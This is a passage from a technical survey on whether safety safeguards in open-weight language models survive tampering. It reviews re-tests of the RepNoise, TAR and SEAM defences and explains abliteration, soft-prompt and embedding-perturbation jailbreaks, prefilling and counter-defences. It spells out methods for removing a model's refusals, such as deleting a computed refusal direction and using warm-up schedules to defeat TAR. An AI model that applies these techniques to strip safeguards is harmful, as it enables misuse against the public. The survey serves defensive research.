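Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens, sets the probability of every other token to exactly zero, and rescales the rest. *Leveraging Pre-trained Models for Failure Analysis Triplets Generation* (2022) gives the formula. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.625, 0.375 and 0. No finite weights can produce that result exactly, because the softmax formula, which turns scores into probabilities, gives every token with a finite score a probability above zero. Very low scores do round to zero on real hardware, so the more important obstacle in practice is that the excluded tokens differ from one context to the next, whereas a fixed output bias bans the same tokens everywhere. In nucleus sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, even the number of candidates changes with the context. The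 exception is k = 1, where the model always picks its top token, because dividing U by a small enough T approximates that as closely as needed.

Prefilling is a subtler case, because text in the context does act like a weight change. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved this for attention followed by an MLP. Let a be the attention output at some token without the extra text, and a + δ the output with it. In the simplest version of their result, the text has the same effect as adding this to the MLP's first matrix W:

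ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying by a confirms this. Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ), which is what the MLP receives when the text is present. ΔW has rank one, like the refusal edit, but it varies from token to token because a and δ do. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to every position in the sequence, each with its own update. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) finds the same dependence in trained prefixes, which re-weight the attention output and add vectors that vary with the token being processed. To replace all these updates, one fixed ΔW would have to satisfy ΔWa = Wδ for every token. A fixed matrix can satisfy as many of these conditions as it has columns, but ordinary use of a model imposes far more.

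In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) looked for a single edit that minimises the average error over many tokens. They tested it on a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, comparing the edited model without the instruction to the original model with it. Both scored 100% on adding and multiplying short lists of numbers. The edited model scored 92.7% against 97.4% on translating French words, and 47.6% against 79.0% on naming capital cities. A fixed edit can thus replace some prompts almost perfectly and others badly. They did not test prefilled answers to harmful requests, so we don't know how closely one edit could imitate a prefill attack.

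Repeated sampling doesn't alter the model's probabilities. It changes how many answers a person draws and which one they keep, and that choice depends on a judge outside the model. Kuo and colleagues' search over edits shows how much selection can add. They tested 96 edited versions of a model on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. By that count, 96% of requests were answered, but this figure describes the whole search rather than any one file of weights. The single version that had done best on a separate set of prompts answered 84%.

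In decoding guided by a second model, the software adds the second model's scores to the first's before it picks a token:

p(i) ∝ exp(z(i) + βg(i))

Here g(i) is the second model's score for token i, and β sets how much that score counts. gpt-oss-120b computes its 201,088 scores from a final vector of 2,880 numbers, so its lists of scores, over all possible contexts, lie in a space of at most 2,880 dimensions. Editing U can change which space this is but can't raise that limit. The sum of two models' scores generally needs more dimensions than the first model has, in which case no setting of the first model's weights will produce the sum in every context.

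In all these cases, someone could still fine-tune the model to imitate the result. The imitation would be approximate, and only testing could show how good it was.

### Consequences for definitions

A claim that a safeguard resists "weight modifications", without further limits, already covers many run-time hooks, including removal of a direction at every layer, unmerged LoRA adapters, and constant steering vectors where the model has a bias term to hold them. A model that fails against one of these hooks also fails against the equivalent weight edit. Arditi and colleagues conclude that their results for the hook also describe the edited weights, so a tester can run whichever is easier.

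Because the two changes are equivalent, a developer who excludes the refusal hook from a claim of tamper resistance must also exclude the weight edit and the rank-one adapter that produces it. The claim then can't cover all "changes to the weights". A claim that covers only "up to 500 steps of fine-tuning" is narrow enough, because the projection takes no training steps. A defence might withstand any fine-tuning of that length and still fail against the projection.

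*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* calls ablation at run time and ablation in the weights "mathematically identical in effect" but assigns them to different threat models. This is reasonable when the attacker has limited access. An intruder who can replace a file on a company's server may be unable to alter the software that runs it. A checksum on the file would detect an edited matrix but miss a hook that makes the same change at run time. An edited file also works for anyone who downloads it, with no special code. These limits don't restrict someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine, since they control both the file and the software.

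Versions with equal outputs can still diverge if someone trains them further, as with the rescaled attention weights that Rosati and colleagues describe. Training can restore an edited matrix's component along r, whereas a hook would keep removing r. To measure how much training restores, Glass and colleagues removed refusal from the weights of five models, which cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%, and then trained the models on ordinary instructions of which about 0.1% ended in refusals. The refusal rate rose to 61%, but training had restored at most 0.79% of what the edit removed. The models were now refusing through a different mechanism, so keeping a hook in place would probably have made little difference.

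Even the widest claim about weights does not cover top-k truncation, prefilling, repeated sampling or guidance from a second model. It also does not cover hooks that respond to the input, such as one that removes a direction only when the activation along it exceeds some threshold. A developer who wants to cover any of these has to name them in the claim.

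## Why did claims to resist fine-tuning fail when others repeated the tests?

In 2023 several research groups found that a small set of examples, or a cheap adapter, was enough to train the refusals out of a chat model. Two defences, RepNoise and TAR, followed in 2024, and their developers reported that they resisted fine-tuning even when the attacker had the weights. Qi and colleagues repeated the developers' tests with small changes, such as a different order of training examples, and some of the repeated attacks left the defended models almost as harmful as undefended ones.

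### RepNoise: turning harmful activations into noise

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, wanted to remove the harmful knowledge that refusal training leaves behind. (Rosati also led the 2026 paper that measures resistance by the number of updates an attacker needs.) If a model's activations on a harmful question and its answer were pure noise, they would carry no information about the text, and the later layers would have nothing to work with. RepNoise trains the model in that direction by minimising

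L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

L_harmless is the model's prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's ordinary abilities. L_noise measures how far the activations at every layer are from random draws when the model processes harmful text. L_harmful is the error on harmful answers, and the minus sign means that training raises it. The constants α and β weight the last two terms. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from keeping outputs safe to eliminating the harmful information inside the model.

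Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They attacked it by fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful questions with compliant answers, at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. A classifier scored the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). After 10,000 examples, the undefended model averaged 0.72 to 0.74 and the RepNoise model 0.12 to 0.13. Without the noise term, the defence scored 0.70 to 0.77, so raising the error on harmful answers did almost nothing by itself against attacks of that size. Extra refusal training did no better.

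The early layers mattered most. When the team froze the first ten or so layers while applying the defence, the model scored 0.72 to 0.73 after an attack, as if it had no defence. Freezing the upper layers, apart from the last one, made little difference. The team took this as evidence that a defence has to reach deep into the model, because a shallow one leaves harmful information for an attacker to recover.

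Qi and colleagues summarise the claim as the model consistently refusing over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The original figures are average classifier scores, not refusal rates, but the reported protection was large either way.

Rosati and colleagues acknowledged that a thorough search over attack settings could still defeat RepNoise, and wrote that it "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence". A model defended with one collection of harmful questions could fail against an attack that used another. Their main results came from tests in which the defence and the attack used the same examples, which is the best case for a defender. The overlap mattered little within a single collection, where scores stayed at 0.14 or below even when they withheld whole categories of harm from the defence and attacked with those.

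One of their appendices warns that a low score can mean the attack broke the model, rather than that the model still works and refuses. In a wider sweep of learning rates, the RepNoise model scored 0.00 at two settings where the undefended model became harmful and still wrote fluently, but the RepNoise model had stopped producing fluent text. An attacker who sees gibberish can start again from the original file with gentler settings.

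Tamirisa and colleagues included RepNoise in their comparison a few months later. After fine-tuning on a different harmful dataset, a RepNoise model answered 74.5% of harmful requests under jailbreak prompts, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary Llama 3 model with refusal training. The two models had different starting points, so the small gap means little, but RepNoise gave no visible protection. This fits the limit its developers had stated.

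### TAR: training against simulated attacks

TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, has two stages. In the version meant to restrict hazardous knowledge, the first stage, called Random Mapping, resembles RepNoise. Random Mapping assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text point towards those vectors.

In the second stage, the software fine-tunes the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. At points along the way, it measures how well the attacked model predicts hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not seen. It then goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would achieve less. For the biology model, it repeated this 750 times. In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

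λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, E averages over the attacks, and L_TR is low when the attack has failed. L_retain is the error on harmless text plus a penalty for changing the activations on that text. The two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

Finding the exact adjustment would mean working out how each of the 64 attack steps depends on the starting weights, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of parameters. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a fixed shift Δ to the weights, so that attack(θ) = θ + Δ. It computes the adjustment at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones. The idea comes from meta-learning, which normally searches for starting weights that help a model learn new tasks quickly, but TAR searches for ones that prevent one kind of learning.

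The choice of L_TR made a large difference. An obvious option is to maximise the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried it, the model learned to make the error explode in the first few steps of the attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They chose to maximise entropy instead:

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

Entropy is highest when the model gives every token the same probability. For Llama 3's 128,256 tokens, that maximum is about 11.76. With this loss, the simulated attacks eventually failed at every step. In a real attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's error never fell below 7. An error of 7 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1,100.

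The table gives results for Llama 3 8B from the first version of the paper, in August 2024. The MMLU column leaves out subjects close to the restricted one.

| Defence | MMLU | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 57.7% |
| Random Mapping alone | 59.7% | 27.3% | 59.4% |
| Simulated attacks alone | 62.5% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
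| TAR (both stages) | 54.9% | 24.0% | 31.3% |

Random Mapping hides the knowledge, but fine-tuning recovers it. The simulated attacks make Random Mapping resist fine-tuning, but they lowered the MMLU score by about 12 percentage points.

The averages cover 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long and some 5,000. On this basis, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". But they also reported that TAR did not withstand the two attacks that trained a LoRA adapter, a weakness they expected future work to fix easily.

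The TAR team had some reason for optimism because they had already fixed one weakness. An attack that trained on harmless text first and hazardous text second had raised an earlier version's WMDP-Bio accuracy to 63.9%. After the team added that attack to the ones simulated in training, it raised accuracy to only 24.7%. However, TAR had not resisted this attack until it was trained against it, even though it had already been trained against other attacks on the same subject. All the simulated attacks on the biology model updated the full set of weights, and the exceptions the team found to TAR's resistance were attacks that did not.

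A later version of the paper describes a narrower test on biology, with 26 attacks of 500 steps each. It reports an average accuracy of 35.2% across three runs of each attack with different random seeds.

### Running the same attacks again

Both papers limited their claims to fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues mostly kept to those limits. They did not prune the models or edit their activations. They attacked the files the developers had released, and for TAR they used the second release by default because its developers asked them to.

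Qi and colleagues' smallest change was to the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. The RepNoise code did not shuffle the examples and always picked the most likely next token, so every run gave the same result. With those settings, they reproduced the published scores. They then turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five models scored almost the same as an attacked model with no defence.

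The results for TAR were similar. Qi and colleagues ran three attacks from the original paper five times each, using the original code. The published accuracies on WMDP-Bio were near 25%, the level of random guessing, for two of the attacks and about 45% for the third. All three figures fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy of Llama 3 without TAR.

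So the published numbers were genuine, but each was a single result, and results varied widely between runs. Suppose an attack fails four times out of five. A tester who runs it once will probably report that the defence held. An attacker who runs it five times has a 67% chance of at least one success, and can keep the successful model and delete the rest. On average the attacker needs five runs instead of one, so the defence does add work, but far less than a reader would assume from a report that the attack failed.

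Both teams of developers had written their own fine-tuning code. Qi and colleagues next replaced it with Hugging Face's standard trainer, which many people have used and improved over the years. The attacks became more reliable against both defences, and against RepNoise they now produced models as harmful as undefended ones.

Errors that Qi and colleagues found in the RepNoise code may be part of the reason. During an attack, the code should measure the model's error only on the harmful answers, but it also counted the questions and the padding (filler tokens that bring short examples up to a common length). The attack therefore partly trained the model to predict filler, which probably made the attack weaker. Qi and colleagues corrected this in their own code and also sampled answers at random, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the trainer.

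Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test examples, which Rosati and colleagues describe as unseen, appeared in the data for both the defence and the attack. It is hard to tell whether this overlap favoured the defence or the attack, since both had trained on the same material. The overlap cannot explain why the re-tests gave different results, because Qi and colleagues used the same data for them.

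### The spike at the start of an attack on TAR

Qi and colleagues examined the training curves to find out why some attacks on TAR failed more often than others. In two of the original attacks, the model's error rose sharply within the first few steps. The gradients, which determine how training changes the weights, were extremely large at that point. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients caused large, unintended changes to the weights and broke the model, so the rest of each attack trained a damaged one.

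Tamirisa and colleagues had seen very similar behaviour with the loss they rejected, which maximised entropy. It had kept the error high throughout the simulated attacks, but those lasted only 64 steps and began at the full learning rate, with no warmup. Much of the protection against a real attacker seems to have depended on the attack starting that abruptly.

If so, an attacker only has to begin gently. A training step can be written as

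θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ · uₜ

where uₜ is the direction of the update and ηₜ is the learning rate at step t. A common technique called warm-up starts with a very small η and raises it gradually. If η rises evenly over w steps, the first step is only 1/w of its normal size. Engineers use warm-up routinely to keep training stable, and one of the original attacks on TAR already included a short one. Qi and colleagues made it longer and had the learning rate fall again afterwards. The spike largely disappeared, the error declined smoothly towards zero, and the attack consistently recovered most of the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

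None of this took any knowledge of how TAR works, and someone could choose the same schedule simply because it is good practice. Tamirisa and colleagues tested many variants but missed an ordinary combination of settings that defeats the defence.

Qi and colleagues also confirmed that a LoRA adapter largely breaks TAR, with otherwise the same settings as one of the full fine-tuning attacks. They object that the original paper gave this result too little weight in its security claims, since LoRA accounted for only two of the 28 attacks in the average. Once merged, a LoRA adapter is a change to the weights, so full fine-tuning could in principle produce the same harmful model. TAR had made such models harder to reach from the released weights by some training methods, but an adapter could still reach them.

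### Recovering knowledge with harmless data

Both defences were supposed to remove information. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on data that did not contain that information. A model that regains an ability from such data must have kept most of what the ability requires. The test cannot confirm that information was removed, because a model that does not recover the ability may still hold the knowledge in a form that this training did not reach.

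Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise by fine-tuning on two sets of 100 examples, neither containing harmful questions. One set trained the model to adopt a new identity as an obedient assistant, and the other consisted of ordinary instructions and answers. Either set restored much of the model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues had also tested attacks of this kind and reported that RepNoise could mitigate them. Different settings may explain the disagreement, since Qi and colleagues trained on their 100 examples many times over.

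These results are weaker evidence about accidents than they may seem. Qi and colleagues took the ordinary instructions from earlier work on finding harmless examples that damage safety, which had selected them by comparing the model's internal representations. In the test of the new identity, the prompts also addressed the model as the obedient assistant, so the attack combined fine-tuning with a change of prompt. An ordinary user would be unlikely to choose data or write prompts this way. Rosati and colleagues did find a milder version of the problem with ordinary data. After they trained a RepNoise model on one harmless dataset, a later attack with 1,000 harmful examples raised its score to 0.27, compared with 0.08 without the harmless training. They identified this as a weakness for others to explore.

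Qi and colleagues trained the TAR model on its "retain set", the text that TAR's own training had used to preserve harmless knowledge. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio largely recovered, both with the original code and with their own. Some of this text could have helped with the test questions, because Tamirisa and colleagues had built the set largely from biology-related documents, using a language model to set aside those about cellular biology. Qi and colleagues therefore go a little too far in calling the text irrelevant to the restricted knowledge. Still, it is much more likely that the model had kept the knowledge than that it went from chance level to relearning most of the subject from documents chosen for being harmless.

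Tamirisa and colleagues had run their own harmless fine-tune on economics. The model's accuracy on economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its accuracy on WMDP-Bio stayed at 24.0%. But economics is far from biology, and they used a much lower learning rate than in most of their attacks. Both results can be right, since TAR may withstand a gentle fine-tune on a distant subject but fail under a stronger one on a subject closer to biology.

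More generally, removing information from activations might not stop an attacker, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the activations change with them. RepNoise pushes activations towards noise at the weights the developer releases, but nothing in its noise term directly limits the activations after a hundred steps of fine-tuning. Rosati states this conclusion in the title of a 2026 paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*.

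Qi and colleagues also raised the score of TAR's first release above 45% without any training, by changing the prompt format and how they extracted its answers. The second release no longer had this weakness, but it reacted too cautiously to harmless biology questions.

### How much resistance was left?

Qi and colleagues report that TAR still made some attacks unreliable, so the re-tests do not show that the defences were worthless. They credit both teams with early progress on a hard problem, and chose these two defences partly because the papers stated their threat models and the conditions under which the defences failed. Both teams had also released their models and code and discussed the work with Qi and colleagues, which made this close a check possible. Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that tamper resistance raises an attacker's initial costs but that attackers can eventually get around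 it.

Rosati and colleagues also judge a defence by whether a successful attack takes more training steps than the attacker can run. A defence that forces an attacker to try several seeds or learn about warm-up might therefore stop a hobbyist who gives up after one failure. It would hardly slow down someone experienced in training models, who would use a good schedule from the start. The original results supported a claim about particular attacks run in a particular way, but people read them as a claim about fine-tuning in general.

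Casper and colleagues see the same gap across the field. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at best. The gap is smaller than it looks, because one step usually processes a batch of examples. With 64 examples per batch, as in most of the attacks on TAR, 300 steps cover 19,200 examples, and a model that withstood them would match many of the developers' claims. But with 8 per batch, as in the RepNoise experiments, 10,000 examples take 1,250 steps. The original claim for TAR needs no conversion, since it was resistance to as many as 5,000 steps.

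Several hundred steps is still an improvement on ordinary methods. According to Casper and colleagues, even leading methods of safety fine-tuning and unlearning have repeatedly been undone within dozens of fine-tuning steps. But they add that longer-lasting defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. TAR's drop on MMLU is one example, and Qi and colleagues found further losses on a wider range of tasks. They also found that the TAR model answered some harmful questions that the original Llama 3 would have refused.

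Researchers have since proposed many more defences. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues listed 2025 papers that use pruning, meta-learning, new training objectives and simulated attacks, and noted that no benchmark had yet compared all these approaches thoroughly. They also noted that each method based on simulated attacks trains against a narrow class of them, which was TAR's problem with LoRA. Training against a wider mix might help, but they also think it possible that no method applied after pretraining can permanently block access to some kinds of knowledge.

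They also question how useful even confirmed resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps would be, because an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle than the computation, but nobody yet knows how much it would slow an attacker down.

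## Do safeguards built against fine-tuning survive edits to activations?

Safeguards built against fine-tuning mostly do not survive edits to activations. They make it hard to train a model to give harmful answers, but someone can often stop a model from refusing without any training, by deleting one direction from its activations. In May 2026 Kuo and colleagues tried this on TAR and on SEAM, a newer defence designed so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model. On one set of requests, the SEAM model went from answering 0% to answering 96%. TAR kept more of its protection, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much.

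### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues estimated the refusal direction r as the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the tokens that the chat template places after the instruction, because by then the model has processed the whole instruction.

Single instructions differ in topic, length and wording. Averaging over each set cancels much of this variation and leaves the difference between the two sets. This gives one candidate direction per layer and token. They tested the candidates on a further 32 instructions of each kind and picked the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best caused refusal when added, with little other change in behaviour.

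This takes no training or gradient computation because the attacker only runs the model, then averages and subtracts activations. The attacker also doesn't need to collect harmful answers, since the model already contains the knowledge and the edit only stops it from refusing to use it.

The edited 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 79.2% of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The edited Llama 2 model of the same size complied with 22.6% when given its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Anyone running the model can delete the system prompt, so the higher figure is the relevant one for open weights.

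*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) replicated the basic result as a check on its own methods, and refusal rates fell from 92–99% to 2–6%. Removing a random direction instead had no effect, so the drop does not come from disturbing the model in general.

There may be more than one such direction. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026), the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B was 65% after removing the difference of means, and 96% after removing five directions found by another method. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they point different ways, though steering along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour. Model size may also matter. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) examined 24 models and found that in those with around a trillion parameters,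 the refusal signal spreads across many layers and experts, so editing a few middle layers is no longer enough.

The estimated refusal direction also depends on the prompts used to find it. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites work by Petrov in which harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones by topic yielded no working refusal direction. The claim that refusal depends largely on one direction therefore describes many chat models well under the usual choice of prompts, but blocking one estimate of that direction may not block the others.

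### Optimised and random perturbations

The other main family of attacks adds something to the model's vectors instead of removing a direction from them. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, froze the weights and attached a few extra vectors to the embedded request. They then adjusted these vectors e step by step to make a compliant opening more likely:

e(t+1) = e(t) − α · sign(∇L)

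L is the model's error on the compliant opening, ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to the added vectors, and α is the step size. Because the vectors don't have to match any token, the search can adjust them continuously, whereas a search over typed text has to swap one word for another.

This attack uses gradients to train a small piece of input, not the model. Schwinn and colleagues reached success rates of 99.4% to 100% on the models they attacked one request at a time. These rates probably overstate how much useful help the attack produced, because they count a request as answered if any attempt during the optimisation worked, and a keyword judge decided what counted as an answer. For Llama 2, counting only the first attempt that triggered the compliant opening gave a rate of 68.5%.

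They also optimised one set of vectors on 130 harmful instructions and tested it on the rest of the collection. These vectors worked at least as often as fine-tuning Llama 2 to remove its safeguards, and took less computation. The same kind of attack recovered supposedly forgotten facts from a model trained to unlearn the Harry Potter books, so it works against unlearning as well as refusal.

An attacker may not need the model's gradients. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the prompt's embeddings and sampled until the model complied. On average, the first success took as little as a tenth of the computation required by earlier attacks.

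Such perturbations can also be added to the residual stream at later layers, where they are called latent perturbations. Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses them as a defence, with a simulated adversary that shifts the activations during training to make good behaviour less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and Wu, 2024) introduced a targeted version of this existing defence, in which the adversary tries to bring out a specific harmful behaviour and the model learns to behave well anyway.

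LAT gives little protection against abliteration (removing the refusal direction), although both work on activations. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) tested a released LAT version of Llama 3 8B. LAT cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that optimises a string of text, from 27.1% to 9.1%, but cut the success rate of abliteration only from 53.3% to 45.0%.

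### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, took a different approach from TAR. They wanted training on harmful data to destroy the model's general ability, leaving it useless to the attacker, but did not try to prevent the training itself.

Let g_harm be the gradient of the model's error on harmful answers, and g_useful the gradient of its error on ordinary ones. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful data moves the weights θ to θ − η·g_harm, where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the error on ordinary text changes by about

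−η · (g_harm · g_useful)

Each step towards harmful answers also makes the model slightly better at ordinary tasks if the gradients for harmful and ordinary tasks point in similar directions, and worse at them if the gradients point in opposite directions. SEAM therefore trains the model to minimise the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

One or two damaging steps would not ruin a model, so SEAM adds a term that raises the error on harmful answers, which forces the attacker to take more steps. Another term trains the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps it stable while the other two terms are applied. Minimising the cosine directly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so Wang and colleagues instead compare gradients at two nearby settings of the weights.

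One attack test on Llama 2 7B used categories of harm that were not in SEAM's training. General ability is the average score on four standard benchmarks.

| Attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| Lowest learning rate | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| Middle learning rate | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
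| Highest learning rate | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

The trap works as intended here. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues call a model compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 and its ability exceeds 30. The gentlest attack in the table narrowly succeeds by that rule, though the resulting model is less than half as harmful as the undefended one.

SEAM's threat model gives the attacker full access to the weights, but the attacker uses that access only to choose better settings for fine-tuning. The trap is also limited to fine-tuning, because it governs what happens when the weights move along the harmful gradient. Abliteration moves them along a direction that the attacker computes from activations, and nothing in SEAM's loss specifies the effect of that change.

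### Abliteration against SEAM and TAR

Kuo and colleagues applied both defences to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the same set of conversations from Anthropic, and then attacked each model with abliteration, prefilling, and both together. The table shows attack success rates on BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions.

| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
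| Undefended | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

SEAM gives little protection against abliteration. On AdvBench, the SEAM model went from 0% to 96% after abliteration, compared with 97% for the undefended model. The SEAM model also did not self-destruct, as its MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5% after a single abliteration edit.

Prefilling added little, but the test used one fixed, generic opening. It had a larger effect on some smaller models. A SEAM version of a small Qwen model went from 1% to 34% with prefilling alone, and a SEAM version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama went from 41% under abliteration to 80% when prefilling was added.

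In the abliteration rates, a request counts as answered if any of 96 single-layer edits (32 layers at three strengths) worked. Kuo and colleagues also report results for smaller searches, using either randomly chosen edits or those that had done best on a separate set of requests.

| Model and benchmark | 1 random edit | 20 random edits | 1 selected edit | 10 selected edits | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
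| SEAM, BeaverTails | 4% | 39% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 4% | 49% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 5% | 56% | 8% | 93% | 93% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 19% | 6% | 15% | 26% |

The conclusion holds for SEAM, because an attacker who tests the edits first needs only one or a few of them. On HarmBench, the single edit that looked best got the model to answer 8% of requests, while the top five together reached 90%. The search matters much more for TAR. Its best single edit reached 6% on BeaverTails, barely above the 5% with no attack, so part of the rise to 26% may reflect having 96 attempts per request more than any real loss of refusal.

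The TAR figures are also uncertain because Kuo and colleagues report them inconsistently. Their main results put abliteration at 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, but their results by search size give 68% and 77% for what should be the same full search. On HarmBench, five random edits reach 52%, which cannot be consistent with 33% for all 96. Only the BeaverTails figure, 26%, is the same in both sets of results.

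Even that figure did not hold in a second experiment in the same paper, which used a different judge on BeaverTails questions. There, abliteration reached 83% against TAR and 98% against SEAM, compared with 99% for the undefended model. The size of TAR's apparent resistance thus depended on the set-up. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%.

SEAM also did poorly against the fine-tuning attack in the second experiment. After training on a mixture with 10% harmful data, the SEAM model answered 73.4% of harmful requests, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. Wang and colleagues had reported a harmfulness score of 9.5 for SEAM after training on a mixture with 20% harmful data. Kuo and colleagues used a newer model and different data to train SEAM, and their attack ran for 20 passes over its examples, so it is hard to say whether the defence or the reproduction was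 weak.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, the 2026 workshop paper, reports similar results for different models. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a 1-billion-parameter Llama with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into pretraining. Combining hostile system prompts with prefilling substantially increased harmful answers, as did removing refusal from the models' internal representations.

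SafeLM is the most interesting of the three because its developers began building in safety during pretraining. They filtered the pretraining text, rewrote unsafe passages as cautionary ones, and added refusal dialogues. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) compared versions of the model with and without each step. According to Young's summary, the version with all the steps resisted abliteration best. That fits the idea that safety taught in several ways is harder to remove with one edit, but the workshop results suggest that the model is still far from safe.

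### Training with the direction removed

The obvious defense against abliteration is to simulate it during training, as TAR simulates fine-tuning. ReFAT, a method from Yu and colleagues, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and, for a random share of them, removes the refusal direction from the model's activations, so the model has to learn to refuse without that direction. Because training keeps changing the activations, ReFAT re-estimates the direction every four steps.

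Yu and colleagues report these attack success rates when they removed the direction from the finished models:

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

The side effects were small. MMLU scores fell by 0.7 points on the first two models and rose slightly on Gemma. The Mistral model complied with 88.4% of harmless requests that sound risky, down from 92.4%, but ordinary refusal training had the same effect. Some attacks still worked, especially prompts that got the model to use Italian or heavy slang, which differ greatly from the English instructions used to define the direction.

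Kuo and colleagues' ART simulates the weight edit during training. It finds the layer where abliteration would help an attacker most, makes the edit there, and computes an adjustment to raise the edited model's error on harmful answers. It then applies that adjustment to the unedited weights, a shortcut much like TAR's. On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, ART cut abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the share of harmless requests refused rose from 0% to 11%.

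On Llama-3.1-8B, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning's at about 77%. Adding ART to TAR brought fine-tuning down to 43% and abliteration to 67%. Combining defences can therefore reduce the success of both attacks, but abliteration still worked on about two in three requests.

How often the simulated attack appears in training also matters. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), which introduced a similar method called DeepRefusal, found that removing the direction too rarely left the model unprepared for the attack, while removing it too often made the model refuse many harmless requests.

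### Spreading or hiding the signal

Other researchers try to leave the attacker with no useful direction to find. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained models to give long refusals with reasons. Abliteration then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for ordinary models. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) offers a possible reason. In a small OLMo model, training on refusals with varied first words spread the change from training over more directions, so removing any single direction had less effect.

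In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) rewrite a few little-used neurons so that a harmful prompt adds a large decoy vector at right angles to the refusal direction. The difference of means then points mostly at the decoy, so an attacker who deletes that direction leaves refusal in place. On Llama 3 8B, this cut the attack's success rate from 85% to 1.8%. But an attacker can remove the decoy, estimate the direction again and repeat. The worst-case success rate for this repeated attack was 65%, and the best defence that used training did only slightly better, at 58%.

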